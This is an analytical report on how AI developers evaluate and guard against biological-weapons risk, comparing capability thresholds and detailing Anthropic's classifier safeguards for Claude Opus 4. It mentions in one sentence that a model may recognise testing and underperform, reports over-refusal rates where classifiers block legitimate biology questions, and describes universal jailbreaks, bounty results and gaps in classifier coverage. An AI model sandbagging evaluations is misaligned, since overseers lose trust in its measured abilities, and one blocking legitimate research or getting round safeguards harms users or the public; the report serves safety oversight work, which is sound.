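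Reflection AI drew a different conclusion from similar scores. It acknowledges that Beam is among the strongest of the models it compared on this test, but still rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means no material increase in danger relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating may be correct on those terms, because GLM-5.2 would remain available online even if Reflection AI withheld Beam. But a baseline that moves with each release can hide a worrying absolute level of ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call this effect "ratcheting" in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The human baseline is useful here because it stays roughly constant as new models are released.

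Once a model has beaten every expert, a further rise from 52% to 54% reveals little about risk, even though nearly half the questions remain unsolved. SecureBio has therefore added an exam on knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have, with written answers instead of lists of statements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points above GPT-5.5, so the exam can distinguish between models for now. SecureBio also gives models long tasks with scientific software, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it.

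SecureBio's own scientists also question the models at length. For GPT-5.5, three specialists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with two pre-release versions. SecureBio reported that the models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail, which probably limits their value to novices, though they may still help experienced people plan. An exam built around right and wrong statements could not have shown this. But conversations are harder to repeat than exams, and three other specialists might have pressed on different points.

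Safeguards need a separate test because a model's capability doesn't show whether it will refuse to help. SecureBio tests safeguards with prompts that its experts have sorted into high-risk ones, which a model should refuse, and safe ones, which it should answer. After the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

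### What STREAM requires developers to report

Outsiders can judge these results only if they know how the developer obtained them. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. Two SecureBio staff members co-wrote it, and 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on it. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

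For a human baseline, the developer should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should report their scores with uncertainty estimates and disclose any difference between their test and the model's, such as experts answering only questions in their own field. The checklist also covers how much time participants had, what resources they could use and what motivated them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that poorly motivated participants set the baseline too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

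These details have to appear in the developer's own report, even if the makers of the test have published them elsewhere. Reflection AI would lose points under that rule because its account of the Virology Capabilities Test gives the experts' average score of 21.1% but leaves out how many experts there were, how long they had and how uncertain the average is.

When people grade written answers, the developer should report how many graders there were, their qualifications and affiliations, and how they were recruited. It should also report what instructions they received, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how often they agreed, and how they settled disagreements. If another model does the grading, the developer should name it and say whether anyone checked its marks against a human's. The Virology Capabilities Test needs no graders because its statements have fixed answers,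 but the developer should still say who made the test and whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key. Details that might help an attacker can go to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. A full score would show only that a developer had reported its methods well, and McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even when the evaluation behind it is badly flawed.

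STREAM also covers tests that have no human baseline, perhaps because recruiting experts would cost too much or raise legal problems. The developer then has to explain what a score means in some other way, and STREAM suggests the Delphi method as one option. Specialists give their judgements separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful member from swaying the others, as can happen when graders argue face to face.

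To show what a good report would look like, McCaslin and colleagues invented an example in which eight biosecurity experts agree, after three rounds, that scores of 45% to 65% are moderately concerning and higher scores are highly concerning. These bands do not apply to the Virology Capabilities Test or any other real exam, so they cannot be used to classify GPT-5.6 Sol's 54%. A real panel could give a developer a cut-off that specialists had chosen before anyone saw the results, which OpenAI lacked when it settled on 8 out of 10 in 2024. The choice of panel members would still affect the cut-off.

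## Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

A developer's obligations come from the capability thresholds in its own safety policy, not from test scores. Each threshold is usually a sentence or two long. Anyone who reviews a new model has to compare the evidence with the thresholds, and small differences in their wording can decide the outcome.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains two biological thresholds, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its model reports. OpenAI also has two, High and Critical, which are set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and reappear as Tiers 2 and 3 in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). Google DeepMind has one critical level, called chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift level 1. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues,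 2026) compares the three companies' texts, using Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Harm | How the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | No baseline in the current wording | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | An overall argument, with no test fixed in advance |
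| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 | An overall argument, with no test fixed in advance |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | The tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Tests, expert red teaming and an overall judgement |
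| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the whole job itself | No baseline in the wording | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a regulated or novel one made without human help | Tests, expert red teaming and an overall judgement |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | No baseline in the wording | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Early-warning tests and expert assessment |

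CB-1, High and Google DeepMind's level are all versions of the question about non-experts that the Frontier Model Forum found in most of its members' thresholds. Anterola and colleagues find this overlap encouraging but warn that the companies agree only on vague phrases. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI define non-experts by their education, while Google DeepMind defines them by their resources. A rich amateur clearly belongs to the group that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about but perhaps not to Google DeepMind's, and the reverse is true of a trained biologist with no money.

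The baseline years also differ. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so any help that people could already get from a chatbot in 2023 counts towards its threshold but not towards CB-2. Nobody can give a control group the internet as it was in 2021, and Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that its own comparison with 2023 was hard to carry out.

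The companies also differ in how much harm their definitions cover. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, figures that also appear in California's law on advanced AI. CB-2 concerns events on the scale of a pandemic. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. Two companies could therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

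### What counts as crossing

OpenAI treats its tests as evidence that can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. The company also uses expert red teaming, consultations and outside evaluations to make what it calls a holistic judgement. In its examples, a model that troubleshoots common failures without being asked belongs in Tier 1, which calls for no special concern, while one that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting" belongs in Tier 2. The distinction is fine, and someone with laboratory experience has to judge which of these a transcript shows.

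Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) describes an alarm that should go off before a model reaches the critical level. The company then assesses how close the model is, consulting internal and external experts "as needed". If it decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may reset the alarm. Version 3.1 also added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN risks that are significant but not yet severe.

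Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In its current policy, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will be decisive, and acknowledges as a drawback that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

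The companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it requires safeguards even during development. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers, access controls and security measures at least as strong as its present ones. For CB-2, it would extend protections of at least that strength to more topics. Google DeepMind may accept a remaining risk partly because similar models with few safeguards are already public. That comparison is a sensible way to measure the risk one release adds, but it risks the ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues describe.

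### How Anthropic's wording changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was called CBRN-3. The summary in its policy described a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" these weapons, but the wording of the detailed definition in an appendix was "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helped with production but not deployment would meet the appendix definition but not the one in the summary.

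The appendix also set out a comparison between what attackers could do with full access to the model and what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had money, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start. This is more precise than anything in the current wording of CB-1, but Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to add stronger protections, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

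Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold in March 2025, and it concerned state programmes with moderate resources. A model would reach the threshold if it could raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons team.

Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May because it could not rule out CBRN-3. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and replaced the two thresholds with CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, keeps the "and", and adds the condition about catastrophic damage. In a post introducing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory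 studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

The new wording soon caused problems too. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's testing and safety, that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. At that time, CB-2 covered significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave significant help, in the literal sense, to people working on novel weapons. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2, because a literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and it said it would probably change the text.

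Since 26 May, a model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for expertise whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to use it to do, from start to finish, work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes suggest that "small" means hundreds, and that the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes.

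This revision required the model to be able to replace a leading specialist, which is far more than the significant help required before. But it lowered the requirement for possible damage from "far beyond" that of COVID-19, as in the April text, to comparable with it.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies, reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That is hard to accept as a description of the text, though it may fairly describe how Anthropic had applied the threshold all along. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Under the April wording, significant uplift to such actors would have largely met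 the threshold.

Anthropic had a good reason to change the threshold's wording. A decent search engine probably gives a team of biologists significant help too, and a threshold that any useful scientific tool can meet does not identify the dangerous ones. Still, the company changed the wording after its models had met the threshold as literally written. An outsider would want to know what the specialists advised before judging whether Anthropic corrected a drafting mistake or loosened the threshold to accommodate its next model.

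### What is public about the specialists' part

Very little of that advice is public. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had chosen which capabilities to prioritise with the help of public research, commissioned research reports, input from expert forecasters, and discussions with domain experts and other companies. It explained the May 2026 revision in one line, as a way "to better track the threat model of concern".

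OpenAI says subject-matter experts inside and outside the company inform its preparedness work. When it identifies risks, it takes in feedback from academics, independent specialists, the Frontier Model Forum and governments "where appropriate". Google DeepMind says the September 2025 version of its framework built on continuing collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government. The Frontier Model Forum held discussions on biological thresholds with people from all three sectors.

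The companies don't identify any advisers in these statements, or any wording that an adviser proposed or objected to. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell, for example, whether a veteran of a weapons programme agreed that the world has only hundreds of relevant specialists. It is also unclear whether anyone told OpenAI that "novice" covers too wide a range of people.

### Expected harm, stage by stage

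Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" has an exact meaning in risk analysis. For one route of attack,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The harm AI adds is this figure with the model minus the figure without it, summed over all routes. A model could increase any of the three terms by leading more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or making each success more damaging.

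An attacker has to get through several stages, and failing at any one of them is enough to stop the attempt. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is a conditional probability, the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier stages will complete this one. People who get through one difficult practical stage are probably more skilled than those who drop out, and so more likely to get through the next. Multiplying the averages for all beginners would therefore underestimate the chance of success.

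Suppose there are six stages, with these invented probabilities:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00002

That is one success in 50,000 attempts. Suppose the first stage mostly involves finding and understanding information, and a chatbot raises the probability of success there from 0.2 to 0.8. The total probability becomes 0.00008, or one in 12,500. The risk is four times as high but still small, because the other five stages are as hard as before. Even perfect advice on the first stage could only multiply the original total by five, since no probability can exceed 1. A model that only doubled the probability of success at each of the three stages set at 0.1 would multiply the original total by eight.

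Whether 0.00008 is small enough depends on the number of attempts a year and the number of deaths per success. If these are ten and a million, which are also invented figures, expected deaths rise from 200 a year to 800.

Some stages can be completed in more than one way. Suppose the first stage is back at 0.2 and the second has two independent routes, each with a 0.1 probability of success. The attacker fails at the second stage only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of getting through is therefore 0.19, and the total becomes 0.000038, almost twice the original figure, without any help from AI. An analyst who knew of only one route would have underestimated the risk by nearly half. However, if both routes depend on the same rare skill, they are not independent, and the true total is below 0.000038. A specialist is needed to judge how many routes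 there are and whether they share a weak point. Anterola and colleagues treat two of their own six stages as having several routes, but they accept that experts dispute this.

### The numbers that only judgement supplies

In cybersecurity, analysts can fill in this formula using records of breaches and simulated networks that models try to break into, then correct their estimates with later data. Anterola and colleagues point out that in biology, analysts cannot observe any of the three terms. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, the probability of completing every stage has never been observed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

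Exams and laboratory trials can help estimate some of the stage probabilities, but specialists still have to judge how well the results apply to a real attack. Estimates of people's intentions, the chance that the authorities would stop them, and the course of an outbreak rest almost entirely on history and informed opinion.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made the most detailed public attempt to fill in the numbers. He works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, and he considered only individuals and very small groups who might try to start an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

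- how many people there are with a given level of education
- what share of them could make a suitable virus in a laboratory
- what share would still be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people would then die

Anyone can look up roughly how many science graduates there are. Righetti estimates that, in a world without AI help, about three in 100 million of them would attempt bioterrorism each year. No survey could confirm this estimate, which draws on case studies of bioterrorism, comparisons with rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists.

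He then considered a scenario in which AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a certain complexity and helped attackers produce plans that an expert panel would call satisfactory. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He equated the extra 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion of harm, which he says meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

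Righetti's 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, a roughly 250-fold range. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The rough agreement lends some support to his estimates, but the reviewers had seen his analysis, so their figures are not independent of it.

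The model is more useful for finding where experts disagree than for its totals. A virologist who thinks 10% is far too high and a terrorism researcher who doubts the figure for intent can each replace one number and see how much the total changes. Righetti put a version online for this purpose.

### Why a common threshold has no number

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that would apply to all three companies and that outsiders could check. They could propose one for cyberattacks, because models can attempt a complete simulated attack on a company network and an independent body can count the successes. For biology, they found no measure that left room for better models to score higher, was accepted beyond one company, and covered the whole path from plan to attack.

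The Virology Capabilities Test has the first two properties but covers only part of the path. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of it, but only the laboratory work. Only Anthropic runs these trials, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

Those trials also show that a precise cut-off can settle little. Anthropic had set a signal in advance at twice the score of people without the model. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97 times, and Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the published figures had no confidence intervals, so Opus 4.5 may not really have been below the cut-off, and Opus 4.6 may not really be less helpful. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could.

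Anterola and colleagues therefore described the threshold they would set if they had the data. Specialists would estimate, as a range, how much a model improves an attacker's chances at each stage. A Monte Carlo simulation would then repeatedly draw a value from each range and multiply the values to get the overall improvement. The model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a limit fixed beforehand. If the limit were a doubling, for example, about a tenth of the simulations would have to show success becoming at least twice as likely.

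Anterola and colleagues add that the improvement must come at the stages that depend on practical skill, materials or operations, because models already do very well at the informational stages. High scores on the virology test would be a precondition, which the best models already meet. The formula itself does not require the improvement to come at the practical stages. In the invented example, help with information alone made success four times as likely, which would pass a test based on doubling. Anterola and colleagues think such help leaves the overall probability more or less unchanged, but that is true only if attackers could already get through the informational stages without AI. Specialists would also need to judge whether attackers could do that.

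The estimates for each stage do not exist yet. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act. Anterola and colleagues want its panels to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefense, as well as biosecurity experts who can explain what a test score means in practice. Better panels would narrow the ranges and reveal disagreements, but nobody could check their estimates against real attacks.

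### The case for words

Critics mainly object that the current thresholds are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI's High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a threat. Anterola and colleagues add that vague thresholds let a company release a model quickly while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, which puts pressure on those competitors to do the same.

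The companies have some good replies. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that describing a model's capabilities measures risk less directly than estimating the probability of harm, but says developers can assess capabilities far more easily. Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024. It stopped because fixed tests may miss new dangers or set off false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed too often. It was probably right, given how quickly models overtook the virologists on SecureBio's exam.

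Vague wording can also make a company act sooner. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, as it had done with ChatGPT agent shortly before. If High had required proof that 10% of novices could succeed, the company could have waited for a trial that takes many months.

Numerical estimates still depend on judgement about the inputs, which readers may overlook. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. He recommends using both written accounts and calculations, since a written account can draw on national-security expertise and add detail, while a calculation shows how uncertain the experts are and which assumptions they disagree on.

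The argument from caution is strongest for the lower thresholds. Anthropic found the safeguards for its lower threshold feasible and their cost reasonable, so it lost little by assuming the worst. It has said that the measures it once envisaged for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A developer in that position has a strong reason to read an ambiguous threshold narrowly, and Anthropic read its CB-2 threshold narrowly and then rewrote it.

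A company could keep its thresholds qualitative and still define their key terms before it tests the next model. Anthropic partly does this in its footnotes to CB-2, which give a baseline year, a rough budget for the attackers and an order of magnitude for the number of specialists. OpenAI's High threshold includes a baseline year but no share of novices, and Google DeepMind's wording includes neither a year nor a figure for "severe".

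## Claude Opus 4: from expert advice to a working filter

Anthropic's lower threshold first affected a release in May 2025, when the company put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that no earlier Claude model had. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The others make the model harder to misuse, and the biosecurity specialists advised mainly on those. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic tested at the same time, kept the company's older protections, which rely heavily on training a model to refuse harmful requests.

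### Who Anthropic asked

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company consulted people with long biosecurity experience at SecureBio and Deloitte, a professional-services firm, and a broader group of experts at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum. From these conversations, Anthropic concluded that making a biological weapon takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, fails easily, and often includes at least one step where people get stuck. The specialists also stressed that AI would add to the danger mostly by helping with slow processes in which someone repeatedly returns for advice. Anthropic keeps the detailed threat models confidential to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders don't know the reasons for its conclusion or whether any of the specialists disagreed.

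Deloitte advised on threats and also helped test the models. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions on biological weapons, worked with SecureBio and the company Signature Science on long virology tasks, graded the plans in Anthropic's main trial, and questioned the models for three days. Because one firm did so much of the work, anything it overlooked could be missing at every stage. SecureBio, the other named adviser, also worked on both the threat model and the tests.

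During the three days of questioning, Deloitte's staff tried the ordinary models and versions without safeguards. They wrote a report, rather than giving a score, on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

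Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic doesn't say which testers or how many, so the remark is hard to weigh. It was still useful, because Claude had already outscored the average expert on some exams, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic's strongest evidence about novices came from a trial with eight to ten people in each group. According to Anthropic, participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

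The internet-only group scored 25% on average (± 13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had estimated in its threat analysis that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The Opus 4 ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

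That was a reasonable judgement with groups this small. The averages are most precise if the ± figures are standard deviations, which describe the spread among individual participants. Even then, a rough calculation puts the true ratio anywhere between about 1.7 and 3.7. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the internet users had scored 20% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have given a ratio of 3.15.

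The upper level is harder to defend. Since the control group averaged 25%, a perfect score in the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of only 4, so no result could have reached 5. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative signal. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also impossible, but if it means an average score of 80%, a strong enough model could have reached it. The trial could therefore provide reassurance, but little or no evidence that a model had clearly crossed the threshold.

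Every plan in the trial contained critical failures, though the Opus 4 group made substantially fewer of them than the control group. The trial therefore did not show that anyone with Opus 4 could have succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are a weaker guide to real attempts, but kept similar levels of concern to be conservative.

### Acting without a finding

The other results were mixed. On the long virology tasks, Anthropic considered scores below 50% reassuring and scores above 80% a sign that a model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other. On Deloitte's 33 questions, the model beat human experts only 17 times, one fewer than each of two earlier Claude models and far below the 27 that would have counted as a warning. Anthropic thought these scores were unreliable because people had graded the answers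 by hand.

Showing that a model has crossed a threshold usually takes trials with people, which are slow and complicated. For Opus 4, Anthropic relied mainly on simpler tests designed to show that a model is below the threshold, but the model did too well on them for the results to be reassuring.

When Anthropic announced the release of Opus 4, it wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, and that it might remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. Its policy let it apply a stricter standard than it was sure a model required. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to put the new protections on its next leading model whether or not it had established that they were needed, partly to gain practice. The specialists' findings on Opus 4 therefore supported a decision Anthropic had largely made already, so the case is a poor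 test of whether their advice could have forced a decision the company did not want.

Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's chief scientist said the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create biological weapons. The evidence did not support a stronger claim. An unnecessary filter would waste some computing and annoy some biologists, but those harms were small compared with the danger if it was real.

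In 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a drawback of acting on uncertainty. A company can add safeguards to its own model because it is unsure of the risk, but that is a weak argument for asking competitors and governments to do the same. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded others. Instead, it had a model that it could not show to be either safe or dangerous.

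### Why the filter targets universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the specialists' advice about slow processes led to a design. The attempts that most worried Anthropic would take weeks or months, and a non-expert would need dozens of answers along the way. To get them from a model trained to refuse, the attacker would need a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. If a jailbreak worked for only one question, the attacker would have to start again with the next. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a field, and particularly on those that leave the answers accurate and detailed.

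Before ASL-3, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak for most AI models. Anthropic aimed to make these jailbreaks rare and short-lived. It did not try to stop people from extracting single facts that are already widely available, or to defend against jailbreaks that work only in some cases.

This choice also determined how much failure Anthropic would tolerate. The company expected that a public, highly effective universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. That may be acceptable if an attacker needs steady help for months, but it is much less reassuring if one afternoon of help is enough.

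### Could one missing fact be enough?

The stage-by-stage formula for the probability of success shows when an afternoon might be enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trained virologist has an 80% chance of completing each of the first five stages but only a 5% chance at the sixth. About one attempt in 61 would succeed. If one good answer raised the chance at the sixth stage to 50%, about one in six would. For a novice with a 10% chance at each of the first five stages and the same 5% at the sixth, that answer would improve the overall chance from one in 2 million to one in 200,000. Both people become ten times as likely to succeed, but only the virologist becomes a serious danger.

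The specialists' advice works better against novices, who lack nearly everything, than against someone who lacks a single piece. The design fits Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, but that threshold did not cover people with more advanced training. Trained virologists are far fewer than science graduates, and most virologists have no wish to hurt anyone, but a safeguard built for novices gives less assurance against those who do.

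Leaving out widely available facts is sensible, because an attacker can look them up. But a skilled person is more likely to be missing something obscure, such as why a particular procedure keeps failing. The classifier is supposed to block that sort of answer too, but if someone got one with a jailbreak that worked only once, the attack would fall outside what Anthropic designed ASL-3 to prevent.

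The assumption is uncertain even for novices. Anthropic concedes that someone might get a good plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. Its own trial gives this worry some support, since people with Opus 4 wrote much better plans within two days. Anthropic thinks that anyone who spends months trying to turn a plan into a weapon is far more likely to benefit from continuing advice. That is plausible, but it rests on expert opinion, not on an experiment comparing short and long use of a model. The company left brief interactions out of its main analysis "provisionally" and accepts that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough.

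### Building the filter

The central safeguard is a pair of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. One reads what the user writes and the other reads what the model is about to answer. Anthropic began by sorting uses of its models into three categories:

- prohibited uses
- uses that might be legitimate but are also relevant to the threat models
- clearly permissible uses

Anthropic calls this written scheme a constitution. The company used it to generate synthetic questions and answers for each category, instead of collecting conversations from users. It then trained language models on these examples to block harmful exchanges and let the others through. These classifiers run during the conversation, so they can stop an answer before the user has received all of it. At first they covered only biological weapons.

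Defining the categories takes biological judgement, especially for the middle one, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask nearly the same question. Training the classifiers is mostly engineering, but someone who knows laboratory work still has to check that the harmless examples resemble what biologists really ask, because a classifier trained on few harmless questions about advanced biology will tend to block them.

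The live classifiers have to be fast and cheap to run, which limits how good they can be. Anthropic therefore runs slower, more powerful classifiers on conversations afterward. These run too late to stop an answer, but Anthropic can use them to measure how often the live classifiers fail and how often they block something harmless. The company also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access credentials, which is security work where knowledge of virology is little help.

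Anthropic pays people who report universal jailbreaks between $1,500 and $26,000, depending on how widely the jailbreak works and how good the answers are. If a skilled tester needs about 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. Judging the answers requires knowledge of biology, in addition to the security skill needed to find the jailbreak. In one set of automated tests, Anthropic used 25 questions from a biology expert and counted an answer as harmful if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. That rule is workable for a novice who needs a whole procedure, but it could classify a shorter answer as harmless even if it contained the one detail a skilled reader was missing.

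When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations of it and train a new classifier on them. The company tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, training on the older half and testing on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing another hour or two, though Anthropic says it may need days to deploy a new classifier. It also expects some future attacks to get past this defence entirely and require a different one.

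Finally, organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic manually checks that an applicant is a genuine organisation, whether it has followed the usage rules and how well it protects its systems. The company keeps monitoring exempt users and can turn the filters back on. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether a laboratory needs to discuss a dangerous pathogen, but preventing the theft of that laboratory's access is again a security problem.

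### Attempts to break it

Before the release, Anthropic held a public challenge with an earlier version of the classifiers. It asked red teamers to get acceptable answers to all eight of its questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight. They needed 50 hours on average, and each needed at least an estimated 33.

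Anthropic also found that jailbroken answers contained less detail than answers from a model without safeguards on seven of the eight questions. On the other question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher. The gap may overstate how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark.

The challenge is only indirect evidence about Opus 4, because the classifiers Anthropic released were smaller than the ones in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless questions. The company warned that they might therefore be less robust. In tests on attacks that had succeeded at an early stage of the bounty programme, the release version blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older system. But results on attacks already collected are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would block new ones.

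A second planning trial measured how much a jailbreak found by an expert red teamer would help novices. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience equally among three groups. One group had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had the protected model and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Participants had up to 16 hours over two to three days to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus, and people with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans.

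The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both of the others. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems at the start. So the jailbreak seems to have made the answers worse enough to remove most of their value.

The trial had eight people in each group, so like the earlier RAND and OpenAI trials, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it could detect a large one, because the unprotected model's advantage showed up clearly. This makes it better evidence than a null result alone. The trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would degrade the answers as much.

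### The cost to legitimate users

A filter that blocked every biology question would do very well in all these tests, so a filter's usefulness also depends on how many harmless questions it lets through. Anthropic's published figures suggest specialists had reason to worry about wrongly blocked questions in 2025. The classifier wrongly blocked 17.9% of the questions in one graduate-level biology set, and retraining it on new jailbreaks raised that share to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably help.

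The release version also blocked the question or the answer for 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic presents this as a measure of how much harmful biology its classifiers cover, but because the test leaves out overtly hazardous material, the figure also points to a risk of false refusals. The filter might block most of a virologist's practical questions about an ordinary lab problem.

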